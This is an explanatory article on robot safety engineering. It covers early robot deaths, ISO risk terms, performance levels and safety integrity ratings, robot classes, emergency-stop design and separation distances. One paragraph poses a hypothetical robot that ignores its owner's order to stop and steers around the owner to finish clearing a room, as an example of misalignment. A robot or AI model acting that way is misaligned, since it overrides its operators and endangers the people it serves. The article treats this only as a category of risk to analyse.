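# Safety mechanisms for advanced robots, and whether they must grow stronger as robots become more capable

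## How robots are kept safe, and what "more capable" means

A robot safety mechanism is any device, program or rule that keeps a robot's movements from injuring people, or that limits the injury. Examples include fences, red stop buttons, sensors that halt an arm when somebody steps too close, software that checks commands before the motors receive them, and laws on what a manufacturer may sell. Engineers took most of the vocabulary from the safety of ordinary machinery. The death of Robert Williams in 1979 is a good case for learning these terms. The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th* counts it as the first killing of a human by a robot.

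### The death of Robert Williams

Williams was 25 and worked at Ford's casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, as one of three operators of an automated parts store. *Family of robot victim wins suit* (1983), an Associated Press report in the Michigan Daily, describes a five-storey machine in which one-ton carts with mechanical arms moved castings on and off shelves. On 25 January (the appeal court's opinion has the 26th), the system appeared to be miscounting the parts in stock, and Williams climbed into the racks to fetch some by hand. A cart's arm hit him in the head and killed him. *Robot Firm Liable in Death* (Kiska, 1983) reports that the machine ran silently and kept working for about half an hour before colleagues who had missed him found his body.

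His family sued the manufacturer, a division of Litton Industries, arguing that the machine should have had devices to warn workers that it was moving. Litton replied that its equipment was not at fault. A jury awarded the family $10 million in 1983, and Litton settled for less without admitting negligence. It then tried to recover the money from Ford. *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1989), the Michigan Supreme Court's ruling, recounts Litton's claim that Ford had agreed to train its workers and to let nobody into the storage area unless the "lock-out", which keeps the machine switched off, was on. Litton lost in the Michigan Court of Appeals (*Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc*, 1987) and again in the Supreme Court. Both courts decided the case under the law of indemnity, so neither decided whether Ford had left the lock-out off.

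The standard terms come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose general standard for machine design is the basis for a family of more specific ones. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010) defines *harm* as physical injury or damage to health, and a *hazard* as a potential source of harm. The moving cart was a hazard every day the store was running, even on days when it hurt nobody. *Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity.

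The severity of harm at Flat Rock is easy to judge, since a one-ton cart can kill, but its probability is harder. According to ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write standards, probability depends on exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. While the machine fetched the parts, people had little reason to be among the racks, so exposure was low. It rose when a man went in because the counts were wrong. The hazardous event was a cart arriving where he stood, which was somewhere carts were supposed to go. He had almost no chance of avoiding it, because it came silently from behind. So the risk could rise from slight to deadly without any change in the cart's behavior.

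No useful machine is free of risk, so designers aim for *tolerable risk*, the level that people accept in a given context under the current values of their society. ISO/IEC call it a misunderstanding to take "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, and their guide recommends writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet". ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft revision of the machinery standard, adds that the tolerable level must at least meet the law and usually lies where further feasible measures or spending would no longer reduce the risk significantly. (The revision was not yet in force in the summer of 2026, when DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026), a notice from the German standards body, invited public comments until 14 September.) Deciding what is tolerable still takes a lot of judgement. A risk that a foundry tolerates among trained adults may be intolerable in a house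 with small children, even if the machine is the same.

A *safety function* is a function of a machine whose failure can immediately increase the risk. The Flat Rock system's ability to stay switched off while a man is in the racks is a safety function, because he is in danger as soon as it fails. Counting castings is not, because if the count fails Ford only loses some production, although a counting fault is what brought Williams into the racks.

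### Design first, then guards, then warnings

If an engineer had inspected the store beforehand and found the risk too high, ISO's "three-step method" would have given the order of steps for reducing it.

1. *Inherently safe design* changes the machine, or the way people come into contact with it, so that the hazard disappears or shrinks. A designer can make a moving part lighter or slower, so that it carries less energy into a collision, or widen a gap until it can no longer crush a hand. At Flat Rock, this might have meant a layout in which nobody ever had to stand where the carts ran.
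2. *Safeguarding* leaves the hazard in place and puts something between it and people. That can be a physical barrier, or a device that detects a person and stops the machine. Emergency stops also belong to this step, as a complement to the other measures.
3. *Information for use* tells people about whatever risk remains, through manuals, signs, warning signals and advice on training.

Designers add safeguards only where they can't practicably eliminate a hazard or reduce it enough through the design itself, and they rely on information for users only to address the remaining risk. They follow this order because features built into the machine tend to stay effective, whereas even a good safeguard can break or a worker can bypass it, and people may not follow instructions.

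*How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) describes two deaths that fit this reasoning closely. Both happened at plants with a working safeguard. In 1981 Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Japanese plant, went to repair a robotic arm behind a fence that cut the robot's power when unhooked. He climbed over the fence instead and accidentally set the arm moving, and the arm crushed him. His colleagues did not know that opening the fence would have stopped the machine. In 1984 an operator in the United States climbed over the safety rail around a robot to clean up scrap metal, instead of using the gate that would have shut the robot down, and the robot's back end crushed him. He had finished a one-week robotics course three weeks earlier.

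Accidents of this kind show how safeguards fail, but not how often, because the deaths that a fence prevents go unreported. Under the draft standard, designers must expect such failures. ISO's rules require them to consider why people might want to defeat a safeguard, for instance because it slows production or is awkward to use. ISO treats safety measures that depend on training or workplace rules as relatively unreliable, and doesn't allow training to replace design or guarding where those are practicable. By that measure, Litton's case against Ford relied on the weakest kind of protection, Ford's promises to instruct people and keep them out. The warning sound that the family's lawyers wanted would also have been third-step protection, though better than no warning.

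Making a robot safe through its design can limit the work it can do. An arm too weak to injure anyone may also be too weak to lift an engine block, which is why many factory robots are strong and stand behind fences.

### Four sources of danger

Robots become dangerous in different ways, and a measure that works against one of them can be useless against another.

A robot can become unsafe because a part fails, as when a brake wears out, a relay sticks, a sensor goes dead or the power supply drops. Safety engineering has its most developed methods for this kind of failure, including scales that rate how reliable a safety function is. A common remedy is duplication. A machine with two independent stop circuits can still stop if one breaks, but duplication doesn't help if a single cause, such as damp or a design error, disables both.

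*The robot misjudges.* Every part works, but the software's model of the situation is wrong. It may mistake a kneeling man for a box, or assume a wet floor has as much grip as a dry one. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots that run on learned AI, lists such faulty models separately from random faults. Duplication helps much less here, because two copies of the same program will make the same mistake. ISO's draft revision also lists unintended "self-evolving behaviour" of AI as a cause of malfunction. This is a concern where a machine's behaviour can change after testing.

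*Someone misuses it.* Much misuse is predictable, and the designer has to allow for it. People are careless, do what is easiest, or feel pressure to keep the line running. Other misuse is deliberate, as when an intruder takes over the controls. Engineers have traditionally separated *safety*, which deals with accidents, from *security*, which deals with attacks. Feng and colleagues argue that the two now merge in robots, because an attacker's laser pulse and an unlucky reflection can cause the same error in a lidar, a sensor that measures distance by laser, and the robot may then hit the same person. ISO's drafters similarly hold that a cyberattack creates no new hazard, since the arm is as heavy as it was before, but is another possible trigger for a hazardous event.

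*The robot pursues its task against its operators' wishes.* In this case, the robot's parts work, its picture of the situation is accurate, and nobody has misused it. Its operators want it to stop or do something else, but it carries on because its controller ranks finishing the task above complying with them. For example, a robot clearing a room might hear and understand its owner's order to stop, yet keep clearing and steer around the owner to do so. Such a robot lacks what AI researchers call *alignment*, agreement between what a system does and what people intend. ISO's draft list of reasons a machine may malfunction does not include this case; the closest entry is unintended self-evolving behaviour.

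Real accidents do not always fit a single category. The Michigan Supreme Court wrote of a "malfunctioning robotic machine" at Flat Rock, which suggests a failed part or faulty software. Litton blamed misuse by the employer, which it said let an untrained man in with the lock-out off. Both could be true. The wrong counts would explain why Williams was in the racks, and the missing lock-out would explain why the carts were still running. Nothing in the case suggests that the machine opposed its operators, and a cart that only moved castings had no means of doing so.

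### Five kinds of capability

People call one robot "more capable" than another for different reasons. Capability, meaning what a robot can do, has at least five dimensions.

- *Physical power* is how much force, speed, weight and reach the robot has. Speed counts for more than one might guess, because the energy of a moving body grows with the square of its speed: an arm that moves twice as fast carries four times the energy.
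- *Range of tasks* is how many different jobs it can do, and in how many kinds of surroundings.
- *Independence from supervision* is how long, and through how many decisions, it operates without a person watching or approving.
- *Number of connected copies* is how many robots share the same software, or take updates from the same source. Feng and colleagues describe fleets whose members all draw on shared AI models and receive new software over the air. An improvement can reach every machine in such a fleet, and so can a mistake.
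- *Foresight* is the ability to predict the results of actions, including how people will respond and whether they will switch the robot off.

A robot can score high on one of these measures and low on the rest. A hydraulic press that a robot loads is stronger than any human but predicts nothing. A small toy with a good AI model might predict its owner's reactions quite well but be too weak to bruise anyone.

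### Three robots

Three machines will serve as examples throughout. The first is a robot vacuum cleaner, which is light and slow. It has a single job, but it works unattended, often in an empty home, and thousands of identical units may take updates from one manufacturer. It plans ahead only enough to find a route around the furniture.

The second is a fenced factory arm. Posch describes the typical industrial robot as a fairly simple machine that strictly follows its program, with a metal arm that may weigh more than an adult and swings fast, whatever is in the way. *Case Study 2* from OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator, describes a car-parts factory where robots grease suspension parts inside fenced cages. Employees enter through electrically interlocked gates, and opening a gate shuts off power to the robots and the machinery around them. The arm doesn't need to make judgements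 about people, because the cage is meant to keep it from ever moving near them.

The third is a humanoid, a robot with roughly the shape and size of a person, working among people in a home, shop or hospital with no fence. It runs on a *foundation model*, a large AI model trained on broad data, which interprets scenes and spoken instructions and chooses actions. It is heavy enough to injure someone by falling over. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that most concentrated on physical safety, with fewer on cybersecurity or standards, and that key safety standards were being adapted more slowly than the technology was advancing.

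| | Robot vacuum cleaner | Fenced factory arm | Humanoid among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical power | Very low | Very high | Moderate, enough to injure |
| Range of tasks | One | A few, each programmed in advance | Wide, and open to new instructions |
| Independence from supervision | High, within its one task | Low: it repeats a fixed program and staff oversee the cell | Varies, from remote control to hours alone |
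| Connected copies | Often many | Usually few | Potentially many, on one shared model |
| Foresight | Route planning only | None | The most of the three, including some prediction of what people will do |

These placings are rough and describe typical machines. A particular arm might be on a network with hundreds of others, and a particular humanoid might do little more than carry boxes. The table gives no single ranking of the three robots, because the arm is by far the strongest but has the least foresight, and the vacuum cleaner works with less supervision than the arm. The claim to be tested is that more capable robots need stronger safeguards.

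## Measuring how strong a safety mechanism must be

Checking whether more capable robots need stronger safeguards requires a way to measure how strong a safeguard must be. Safety engineers start by estimating the risk a machine would pose with no protection and dividing it by the risk people will tolerate. The result, called the *risk reduction factor*, is how many times smaller the risk must become.

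Suppose a factory arm in an open hall would crush somebody who walked into its path about once every 5 years. The factory tolerates one such injury in 10,000 years. The severity is the same in both cases, so only the frequencies matter, and the safety mechanisms must make injuries less frequent by a factor of 10,000 ÷ 5 = 2,000. A fence that turns back nine people in ten provides a factor of 10. The tenth person enters through the gate, so the gate's interlock, a switch that stops the arm when the gate opens, must provide the remaining factor of 200. It may fail to protect at most one in 200 of the people who enter. If the factory tolerated one injury in 1,000 years, the interlock would need to provide a factor of only 20.

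### Four aspects of strength

The interlock can leave that person unprotected in four ways. It may have broken, which is a problem of *reliability*. It may work but stop the arm too late, which is a problem of *speed*. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard assumption that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second, so a stop that takes half a second needs at least 80 centimetres between the gate and the arm. The person may have come in through a gap with no switch, which is a problem of *coverage*. Or a colleague may have taped the switch down to save time, which is a problem of *resistance to defeat*.

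If these four shortfalls rarely coincide, the share of dangerous entries that still end in injury is roughly the sum of their shares, and the risk reduction factor is one divided by that sum. For a factor of 200, the sum must be no more than 0.5%. If workers have taped down the switch on 1% of entries, the factor cannot exceed 100, even if the switch never breaks. *Required strength* therefore means the combination of reliability, speed, coverage and resistance to defeat that reduces the risk to the tolerable level, although the standard rating scales mostly measure reliability.

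### The risk graph

Designers of a new robot have no accident record from which to work out a ratio. The standard ISO 13849-1, which deals with the safety-related parts of machine controls, offers them a short cut called the risk graph. It is a decision tree with three questions, and it leads to a *required performance level* for one safety function, from PL a (the least demanding) to PL e. Jacobs, in *Safety Requirements for Industrial and Service Robots*, sets out the choices:

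1. *Severity.* S1 is a slight injury, usually reversible. S2 is a severe one, usually irreversible, and includes death.
2. *Exposure.* F1 means that people are in danger seldom or briefly, F2 that they are in danger often or for long periods. A common dividing line is once every fifteen minutes.
3. *Possibility of avoidance.* P1 means that a person can get out of the way under certain conditions, P2 that this is scarcely possible. In the 2023 edition, according to IBF Solutions, a firm that sells software for machine-safety assessments, designers settle this by grading five factors, one of which is how fast the dangerous situation develops.

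| | P1: avoidable | P2: hardly avoidable |
|---|---|---|
| S1, F1: slight injury, rare exposure | PL a | PL b |
| S1, F2: slight injury, frequent exposure | PL b | PL c |
| S2, F1: severe injury, rare exposure | PL c | PL d |
| S2, F2: severe injury, frequent exposure | PL d | PL e |

Designers can work out the required level from the graph by counting. Severe injury raises it by two levels, and frequent exposure and a hazard that is hard to avoid raise it by one each. DGUV's *Fourth Edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a commentary from the umbrella body of Germany's accident insurers, describes the annex containing the graph as informative, which means designers may use another method. It also points to a new note that the standard is geared towards stationary machinery, although the standard covers mobile machines too.

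The first example is a robot vacuum cleaner with a bumper that stops it when it touches something. A knock on the ankle is a slight injury (S1). People at home are often near the machine (F2), but they can step aside (P1), so the bumper needs PL b, or PL a if the machine only runs while everyone is out. The circuit that keeps the battery from overheating needs PL e, because a fire can kill (S2), the household sleeps near the charger every night (F2), and sleeping people may not get out in time (P2). In practice, makers of vacuum cleaners follow standards for household appliances, so this is only an exercise, but it shows that a performance level belongs to one safety function, and that even a harmless-looking robot can have functions at both ends of the scale.

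On the fenced factory arm, the gate interlock is the function to rate. The arm can kill (S2) and is too fast to dodge (P2), but staff go in only a few times a week (F1), so the interlock needs PL d. If workers had to enter every ten minutes to load parts, the interlock would need PL e.

The humanoid needs a safety function that keeps it from walking into people. It is heavy enough to break bones (S2) and has people around it all day (F2). If it moves slowly, a healthy adult can step out of its way (P1), so the function must meet PL d. A toddler or a bedridden patient can't (P2), which raises the requirement to PL e. So a humanoid in a nursery needs a more reliable safety function than the fenced arm, although the arm is far stronger.

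Of the five kinds of capability, physical power affects the graph's result most directly, because force and weight affect how severe an injury could be and speed affects how easily people can avoid harm. Independence and range of tasks count only indirectly, for instance if they bring a robot into rooms full of people. The graph leaves out foresight and the number of connected copies. Because the designer rates one machine at a time, a fault that could affect a whole fleet at once is rated no higher than a fault in one robot.

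### From letters to failure rates

Each performance level corresponds to a range of *dangerous failures per hour*, meaning failures that leave the safety function unable to protect anyone. The other common scale, the safety integrity level (SIL), comes from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The two scales match up as follows.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time to one failure, running nonstop | SIL |
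|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years | none |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years | 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years | 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years | 2 |
| e | below 10⁻⁷ | more than 1,140 years | 3 |

The long times are averages over many machines and don't mean that a single switch will last for centuries. A dangerous failure leads to an accident only when somebody relies on the safety function before anyone has noticed the fault.

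Failures per hour is a sensible measure for a function that is used often, such as an interlock on a gate that staff open all day. Once the interlock breaks, the next person through the gate is in danger, so accidents happen about as often as breakdowns. A function needed less than once a year can stay broken for months without harming anyone, so the general standard IEC 61508 rates such functions on a separate scale, based on the chance that the function fails when called on. SIL 1 covers functions that fail between once in 10 and once in 100 calls. Each further level is ten times stricter, up to SIL 4, which allows one failure in 10,000 to 100,000 calls. The risk reduction factor is one divided by this chance, so SIL 2 corresponds to a factor between 100 and 1,000.

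In the earlier example, people seldom misused the gate, and its interlock had to reduce the risk by a factor of 200. Suppose the interlock has one dangerous failure per million hours and staff test it once a year, or every 8,760 hours. A fault can arise at any point in the year, so on average it stays hidden for half a year. The chance that the interlock is broken at a given moment is therefore about 0.000001 × 8,760 ÷ 2 = 0.0044, or 1 in 228, which is just good enough. If staff tested it every two years, the chance would be 1 in 114, and the same interlock would be too weak. By its failure figures alone, this interlock is SIL 2 on the scale for mechanisms that are rarely called on and SIL 1 on the scale based on failures per hour, so a SIL quoted without its scale can mislead. Machinery standards use the hourly scale.

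### What earns a rating

A designer who wants a high rating can begin with good components, whose quality engineers measure by *mean time to dangerous failure*. For most designs, ISO 13849-1 lets a designer claim no more than 100 years for one channel (a single path from sensor to motor control). That is 876,000 hours, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, which is within PL c. This is why a single channel without self-testing can't get beyond PL c, as *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) points out.

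To reach a higher level, the designer must add testing or a second channel. The standard sorts the layouts into *categories*. Categories B and 1 have one channel, and a single failure may lead to an accident. In category 2, the channel tests itself at intervals and will probably detect a fault before anyone is hurt. Categories 3 and 4 duplicate the sensors and the control, so either channel can stop the machine on its own. Category 4 also protects against an accumulation of undetected faults.

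Duplication adds much less safety without *diagnostic coverage*, the share of dangerous failures that the system detects. If one of two channels fails undetected, the machine may run for years on the other alone. In a Siemens emergency-stop design that Ding and colleagues use as their reference, comparing the two channels' signals brings coverage to at least 99%.

Even then, a *common cause* can disable both channels together. If each channel has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being broken at a given moment, and the channels fail independently, both are broken 1 time in a million. Ding and colleagues cautiously assume that 10% of failures hit both channels, in which case both are broken about 1 time in 10,000, a hundred times as often. ISO 13849-1 addresses this problem with a checklist on which designers earn points for measures such as separating the wiring or building the two channels with different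 technology. A redundant design needs at least 65 points. ISO's *Safety of machinery — Safety-related parts of control systems — Part 3* (2026), a technical report, offers an alternative to the standard's simplified arithmetic. It calculates failure rates with Markov models, which follow a system as it passes between working and failed states.

A safety function usually runs through several devices, and all of them have to work. Ferraro and colleagues give the example of a protective stop that combines a robot's stop, rated PL b, with its gripper's stop, rated PL c. If the designer knows only these ratings and not the underlying failure rates, they can claim no more than PL b for the whole function, even with a better gripper.

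### Requirements that differ between robots

Standards for particular machines often state the required level outright, so that designers need not work through the risk graph each time. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1, the standard for industrial robots, treated them all alike. Their safety functions had to reach PL d with a category 3 layout, whether the robot could lift a car door or only a pencil. The third edition, from February 2025, divides robots into two classes. According to Ferraro and colleagues, a robot belongs to Class I only if it meets three conditions:

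- its moving parts weigh 10 kilograms or less;
- its tool can move no faster than 250 millimetres per second;
- it can press with a force of no more than 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a 5-kilogram bag.

All other robots are Class II. Safety functions in a Class I robot need at least PL b or SIL 1, while those in a Class II robot still need PL d or SIL 2. These minimum requirements differ by a factor of 3 to 100 in failures per hour. Designers of Class II robots may now also use a layout other than category 3 if they can show fewer than 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, less than half of what PL d normally allows.

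The limits are low. Ten kilograms moving at 250 millimetres per second carry about 0.3 joules, the energy of an apple that has fallen 30 centimetres. The 50-newton limit, which the drafters based on pain experiments at the University of Mainz, is below the force at which pain begins on any body part tested. A moving base counts towards the robot's weight, so most mobile robots are in Class II. In *The new standards for industrial robots*, IBF Solutions expects the vast majority of industrial robots to be in that class.

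Designers must judge the three limits by what the robot could do with its safety functions switched off. Otherwise the reasoning would be circular. A powerful arm with a software speed limit would count as slow, so the speed limit would need only PL b, and a single failure of that limit would let the arm move at full speed.

The required strength here clearly rises with capability, but only with physical power. An arm with an advanced AI model and one that repeats a fixed program fall into the same class if they weigh the same and push equally hard. Even for physical power, the class alone doesn't determine the required strength, because Part 1 of the standard covers the bare robot, and the danger may lie in the tool. Ferraro and colleagues note that a Class I arm used for a high-risk job may need functions at PL c or above, and they contrast welding with inspection. Part 2 covers the finished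 installation and gives default levels for each function, such as PL d for a protective stop and PL c for an emergency stop. Designers can depart from a default if they do a fuller risk assessment. The European Commission listed both parts in the EU's Official Journal on 7 September 2026, so machines built to them are now presumed under EU law to meet the safety requirements the two parts cover.

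Neither part applies to consumer products or to robots among the public. The nearest equivalent for a humanoid in a home is ISO 13482, whose current edition is still *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014). It distinguishes mobile servant robots, physical assistant robots such as powered exoskeletons, and person carriers. A draft of that edition, presented by Jacobs, also graded robots within a type. One group of person carriers was small, light, slower than 1.6 metres per second and only partly autonomous, with one passenger standing on a footboard. The other group included all other person carriers, among them large, fast and fully autonomous vehicles.

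| Safety function (draft of ISO 13482:2014) | Small, slow carrier | All other carriers |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | PL d | PL d |
| Protective stop | PL c | PL e |
| Speed control | PL c | PL e |
| Stability | PL b | PL d |
| Avoiding collisions | not applicable | PL e |

Here autonomy is one of the criteria, but it is grouped with size and speed, so the table can't show how much it matters on its own. The emergency stop has the same level in both groups. According to a footnote to the last line, sensors might not be able to reach the required PL e, in which case designers were to reduce the sensors' limitations as far as was reasonably practicable.

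In June 2026, ISO still listed a second edition as a final draft in the approval phase. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), an earlier draft, drops person carriers, adds cybersecurity rules and contains a binding annex of performance requirements for safety functions. It excludes cleaning robots covered by appliance standards, so it would not cover the vacuum cleaner.

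### What the ratings leave out

Failure rates suit hardware because hardware wears out. Relays of the same model fail at a fairly steady rate, which a manufacturer can measure by counting failures. Software doesn't wear out, but a program that mistakes a kneeling man for a box will do so whenever the same image recurs. How often that happens depends on where the robot works, so the same vision system might have a far higher failure rate in a kindergarten than in a warehouse.

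Standards handle ordinary safety software mainly through rules for how engineers write and check it. These rules are harder to apply to a learned controller, because its behaviour comes from training and there is little code to review. Engineers could instead estimate its failure rate by testing. If it runs for N hours without a dangerous failure, they can be 95% confident, as a rule of thumb, that the true rate is below 3/N per hour. To support the PL d limit of one dangerous failure per million hours, they would need 3 million hours without one, or about four months of nonstop running by 1,000 robots. A large fleet could manage this, but the result would hold only for similar surroundings, and a software update could require repeating the test.

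Ding and colleagues at Siemens built a work cell around a Unitree G1 humanoid. They could apply the standard methods to the light curtain, stop button and safety controller, but the robot's balance software has no established failure rate, so the stop as a whole has no performance level. ISO (2020) published test methods for personal care robots, including tests of how reliably the robots make autonomous decisions, but warned that few people had tried the methods.

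Ratings also cover only the hazards that designers have thought of. Designers list the hazards, give each one a safety function where it needs one, and rate those functions, so a hazard missing from the list gets neither. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) gives the example of a rubbish-collecting robot that picks up somebody's medical supplies or knocks over a charcoal grill and scatters the embers. Either accident could happen even if every stop circuit in the robot were rated PL e and working perfectly. This gap in coverage will probably widen as robots take on more tasks, because a robot can misuse any object it can handle.

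Failure figures also don't account for people deliberately defeating a safety mechanism. The man who climbed the fence at a Japanese plant in 1981 would still have died if its power switch had been rated PL e. The 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 has clauses on reducing people's motivation to defeat safety functions and on remote access, according to IBF Solutions' comparison of the editions. But the calculated failure rate stays the same whether a designer follows those clauses or makes a guard so awkward that workers tape down its switch. Nor can anyone estimate an attacker's chance of success from how often relays wear out, because an attacker looks for the weakest point and tries again after failing.

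## The emergency stop

A person triggers an emergency stop with a single action, usually hitting a large red button, to avert or reduce a danger. Unlike most safety functions, it can work against hazards that nobody foresaw. A bystander who sees a robot scattering embers from a charcoal grill can stop it even if the designers never considered grills. This is a good reason to keep a button on machines that already have automatic safeguards.

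The standard for the button is ISO 13850, whose 2015 edition is still in force, although ISO has had it under review since October 2025. ISO requires the emergency stop to be available at all times and to override everything else the machine is doing, without interfering with other protection such as the release of trapped people. The stop must not create new hazards. Nobody should have to weigh the consequences before pressing the button, because a worker who wonders whether stopping the arm will drop its load on a colleague may hesitate too long.

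### Emergency, protective and normal stops

A protective stop can have the same effect on the motors, but a sensor or safety controller triggers it automatically. For example, a robot halts when a person walks through a light curtain, a set of light beams across an opening, and interrupts a beam. Most protective stops are routine. MiR, which makes mobile robots, says on its support page *Types of stop* that one of its robots can resume by itself two seconds after a protective stop, but enters an emergency stop only when someone physically presses a button.

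A normal stop is for ordinary shutdowns, such as the end of a shift. IBF Solutions explains that the 2025 standards for industrial robots now require a normal stop as a safety function, partly so that workers don't use the emergency button instead. Frequent use can wear out the emergency button, which MiR's *Emergency stop* warns is not designed for it and may then fail in a real emergency.

ISO treats the emergency stop as a supplement to other protection, and designers may not use it in place of guards or automatic safety functions. The older edition, ISO (1996), described it as a backup. A light curtain reacts to anyone who crosses it, but a button does nothing until somebody notices the danger and presses it, often after the danger has begun. This helps explain why the default rating for an emergency stop in a robot installation is PL c, one level below the protective stop.

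### Stop categories and resetting

Stopping a machine and cutting its power are separate steps, and designers can combine them in different ways. Schneider Electric, which makes electrical equipment, sets out the standard *stop categories*:

- *Category 0* cuts the power to the motors immediately. The machine coasts to a halt, or its brakes clamp on.
- *Category 1* uses the motors to bring the machine to a controlled halt, and then cuts the power.
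- *Category 2* also brings the machine to a controlled halt, but leaves the power on.

The electrical standard quoted in a manual from the motor manufacturer JVL requires an emergency stop to be category 0 or 1, depending on the risk assessment. Category 2 suits a brief protective stop, because the robot can hold its position and then resume. In an emergency, a category 2 stop would leave the motors powered next to someone who may be hurt or trapped, and a further fault could set them moving.

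Category 0 is the simplest, since it needs no working software, but it isn't always the safest. A heavy spinning blade may take longer to stop by coasting than by braking under power. A magnetic gripper drops its load without current, so ISO notes that designers may have to keep such equipment running during a stop. A walking humanoid falls over if its motors lose power.

After an emergency stop, the button *latches*, which means it stays down and no start command works until someone releases it by hand. Releasing it makes a restart possible but must not itself restart the machine. ManualsLib's *About emergency stops*, from a safety manual for industrial robots, adds that people can release the button only at the device where it was pressed, and must first inspect the machine to find out why it was pressed. Without these rules, a colleague at another panel could start the robot while the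 person who stopped it was still reaching inside.

Protective stops may reset automatically, but this is dangerous where a person can walk through the sensor's field. Once the person is past a light curtain, for example, its beams are clear again and the robot might restart while they are inside the cell. In the Siemens humanoid cell, Ding and colleagues therefore require an operator to acknowledge every stop, including those the light curtain triggers.

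### From the button to the motors

Engineers divide a stop into *detection*, *evaluation* and *reaction*. Ding and colleagues use a Siemens emergency stop, designed for an ordinary machine, as their reference. It works as follows.

1. Someone presses the button. The button signals through two channels to an input module, which compares them.
2. A fail-safe controller, a computer built to detect its own faults, reads the signals and switches off its output.
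3. Two contactors, heavy electrically operated switches, open and cut the power to the motors. If one sticks, the other still breaks the circuit. The controller monitors both.

| Stage | Parts | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Emergency stop button | 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Evaluation | Controller with input and output modules | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Reaction | Two contactors | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ |
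| Whole chain | | about 7.4 × 10⁻⁹ |

The rates are added together because a failure at any stage defeats the stop. The total equals one dangerous failure in about 15,500 years of nonstop running, roughly a fourteenth of the maximum rate PL e allows. About two-thirds of it comes from the electronics in the middle of the chain. These shares depend on the method of calculation. Under the parallel standard IEC 62061, the same two contactors have a rate of 7.30 × 10⁻⁹, five times as high, and become the largest contributor. The chain still gets SIL 3, the top machinery rating.

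Commercial robots can reach such ratings. Doosan Robotics' *Safety-Rated Stop Function* gives 2.87 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour for the emergency stop on one of its robots (PL e) and 3.92 × 10⁻⁷ for the automatic protective stop (PL d). The emergency stop on that robot is therefore about 14 times as reliable as the protective stop, whereas ISO's default ratings rank the protective stop higher.

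The contactors can have a known failure rate because they do a simple job that manufacturers have tested over many cycles. In the Siemens humanoid cell, a radio message and the robot's own balance software replace the contactors, so the stop there has no performance level.

### How far away a person must be

A stop that works can still come too late. To place a light curtain or similar sensor, designers calculate a *separation distance*, the minimum distance between the point where the sensor detects a person and the hazard. The classic formula is

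S = K × T + C

where K is the speed at which the person approaches, T is the time from detection until the machine is safe, and C allows for how far a body part can reach past the sensor before it reacts. For a walking person, K is 1,600 millimetres per second.

Without C, a machine that stops in 0.3 seconds needs 1,600 × 0.3 = 480 millimetres of separation. One that takes 1.1 seconds needs 1,760 millimetres, so it takes up much more factory floor. For a light curtain, C is 8 × (d − 14), where d is the width in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. A curtain that detects objects 30 millimetres wide adds 128 millimetres, because fingers can slip between the beams before the hand interrupts one.

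The 1.1 seconds is Ding and colleagues' worst-case estimate for their humanoid. Sensing, computing and radio transmission together usually take about a tenth of a second, and the robot then needs 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to stop. But the estimate holds only if the radio message arrives within its usual 39 milliseconds, and the system tolerates delays of up to 192 milliseconds. With that delay and the worst case for every other stage, the total is about 1.27 seconds and the distance just over 2 metres.

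The current edition of the placement standard, ISO 13855:2024, replaces C with two allowances, one for reach and one for factors such as measurement error and weakening brakes. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, also describes a new term for hazards that move towards the person. This term can greatly increase the distance required for mobile robots. If the humanoid walks towards someone at 1 metre per second and doesn't slow down until the last moment, it covers up to 1.1 metres during the stop, and the required distance grows from 1.76 to 2.86 metres.

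The ISO standard covers only people aged 14 and over and excludes running, jumping and falling, so designers can't use it to calculate how far a household robot should keep from a toddler who runs at it.

The formula applies to automatic safeguards. An emergency stop has a further delay, because a human has to notice the danger and press the button. If this takes a colleague two seconds, a person walking towards the robot covers 3.2 metres before the stop chain begins to work.

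### Whether anyone presses it in time

An emergency stop can prevent an injury only if someone is present, sees the danger, and can reach the button in time. They must also know that the button exists and feel entitled to use it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots that run on learned AI, similarly notes that human intervention in general offers little protection if operators notice a problem too late or lack the information, time or authority to act.

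The early robot deaths show how these conditions fail. A button on the wall would not have saved Robert Williams, who was alone and had no warning of the cart. Kenji Urada had colleagues nearby, but they did not know how to stop the arm.

These conditions also limit how much a better button can help. Suppose that people press it in time in nine emergencies out of ten. The tenth goes unprotected however good the hardware is, so the risk reduction factor can't exceed 10. If staff test the stop once a year, the Siemens reference chain will fail on about 1 press in 31,000, and a chain at the weak end of PL c on about 1 in 76. Replacing the weaker chain with the stronger one raises the factor only from about 9 to just under 10. Moving the button closer to where people work might well reduce risk more.

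Some kinds of capability make the conditions harder to meet. Speed, for example, leaves less time to press the button. During the colleague's two seconds, a tool moving at 250 millimetres per second, the upper limit for a robot's reduced-speed setting, travels half a metre. At 2 metres per second it travels 4 metres, probably far enough to reach anyone near the arm. A heavy robot does more damage than a light one, but at the same speed it leaves just as much time.

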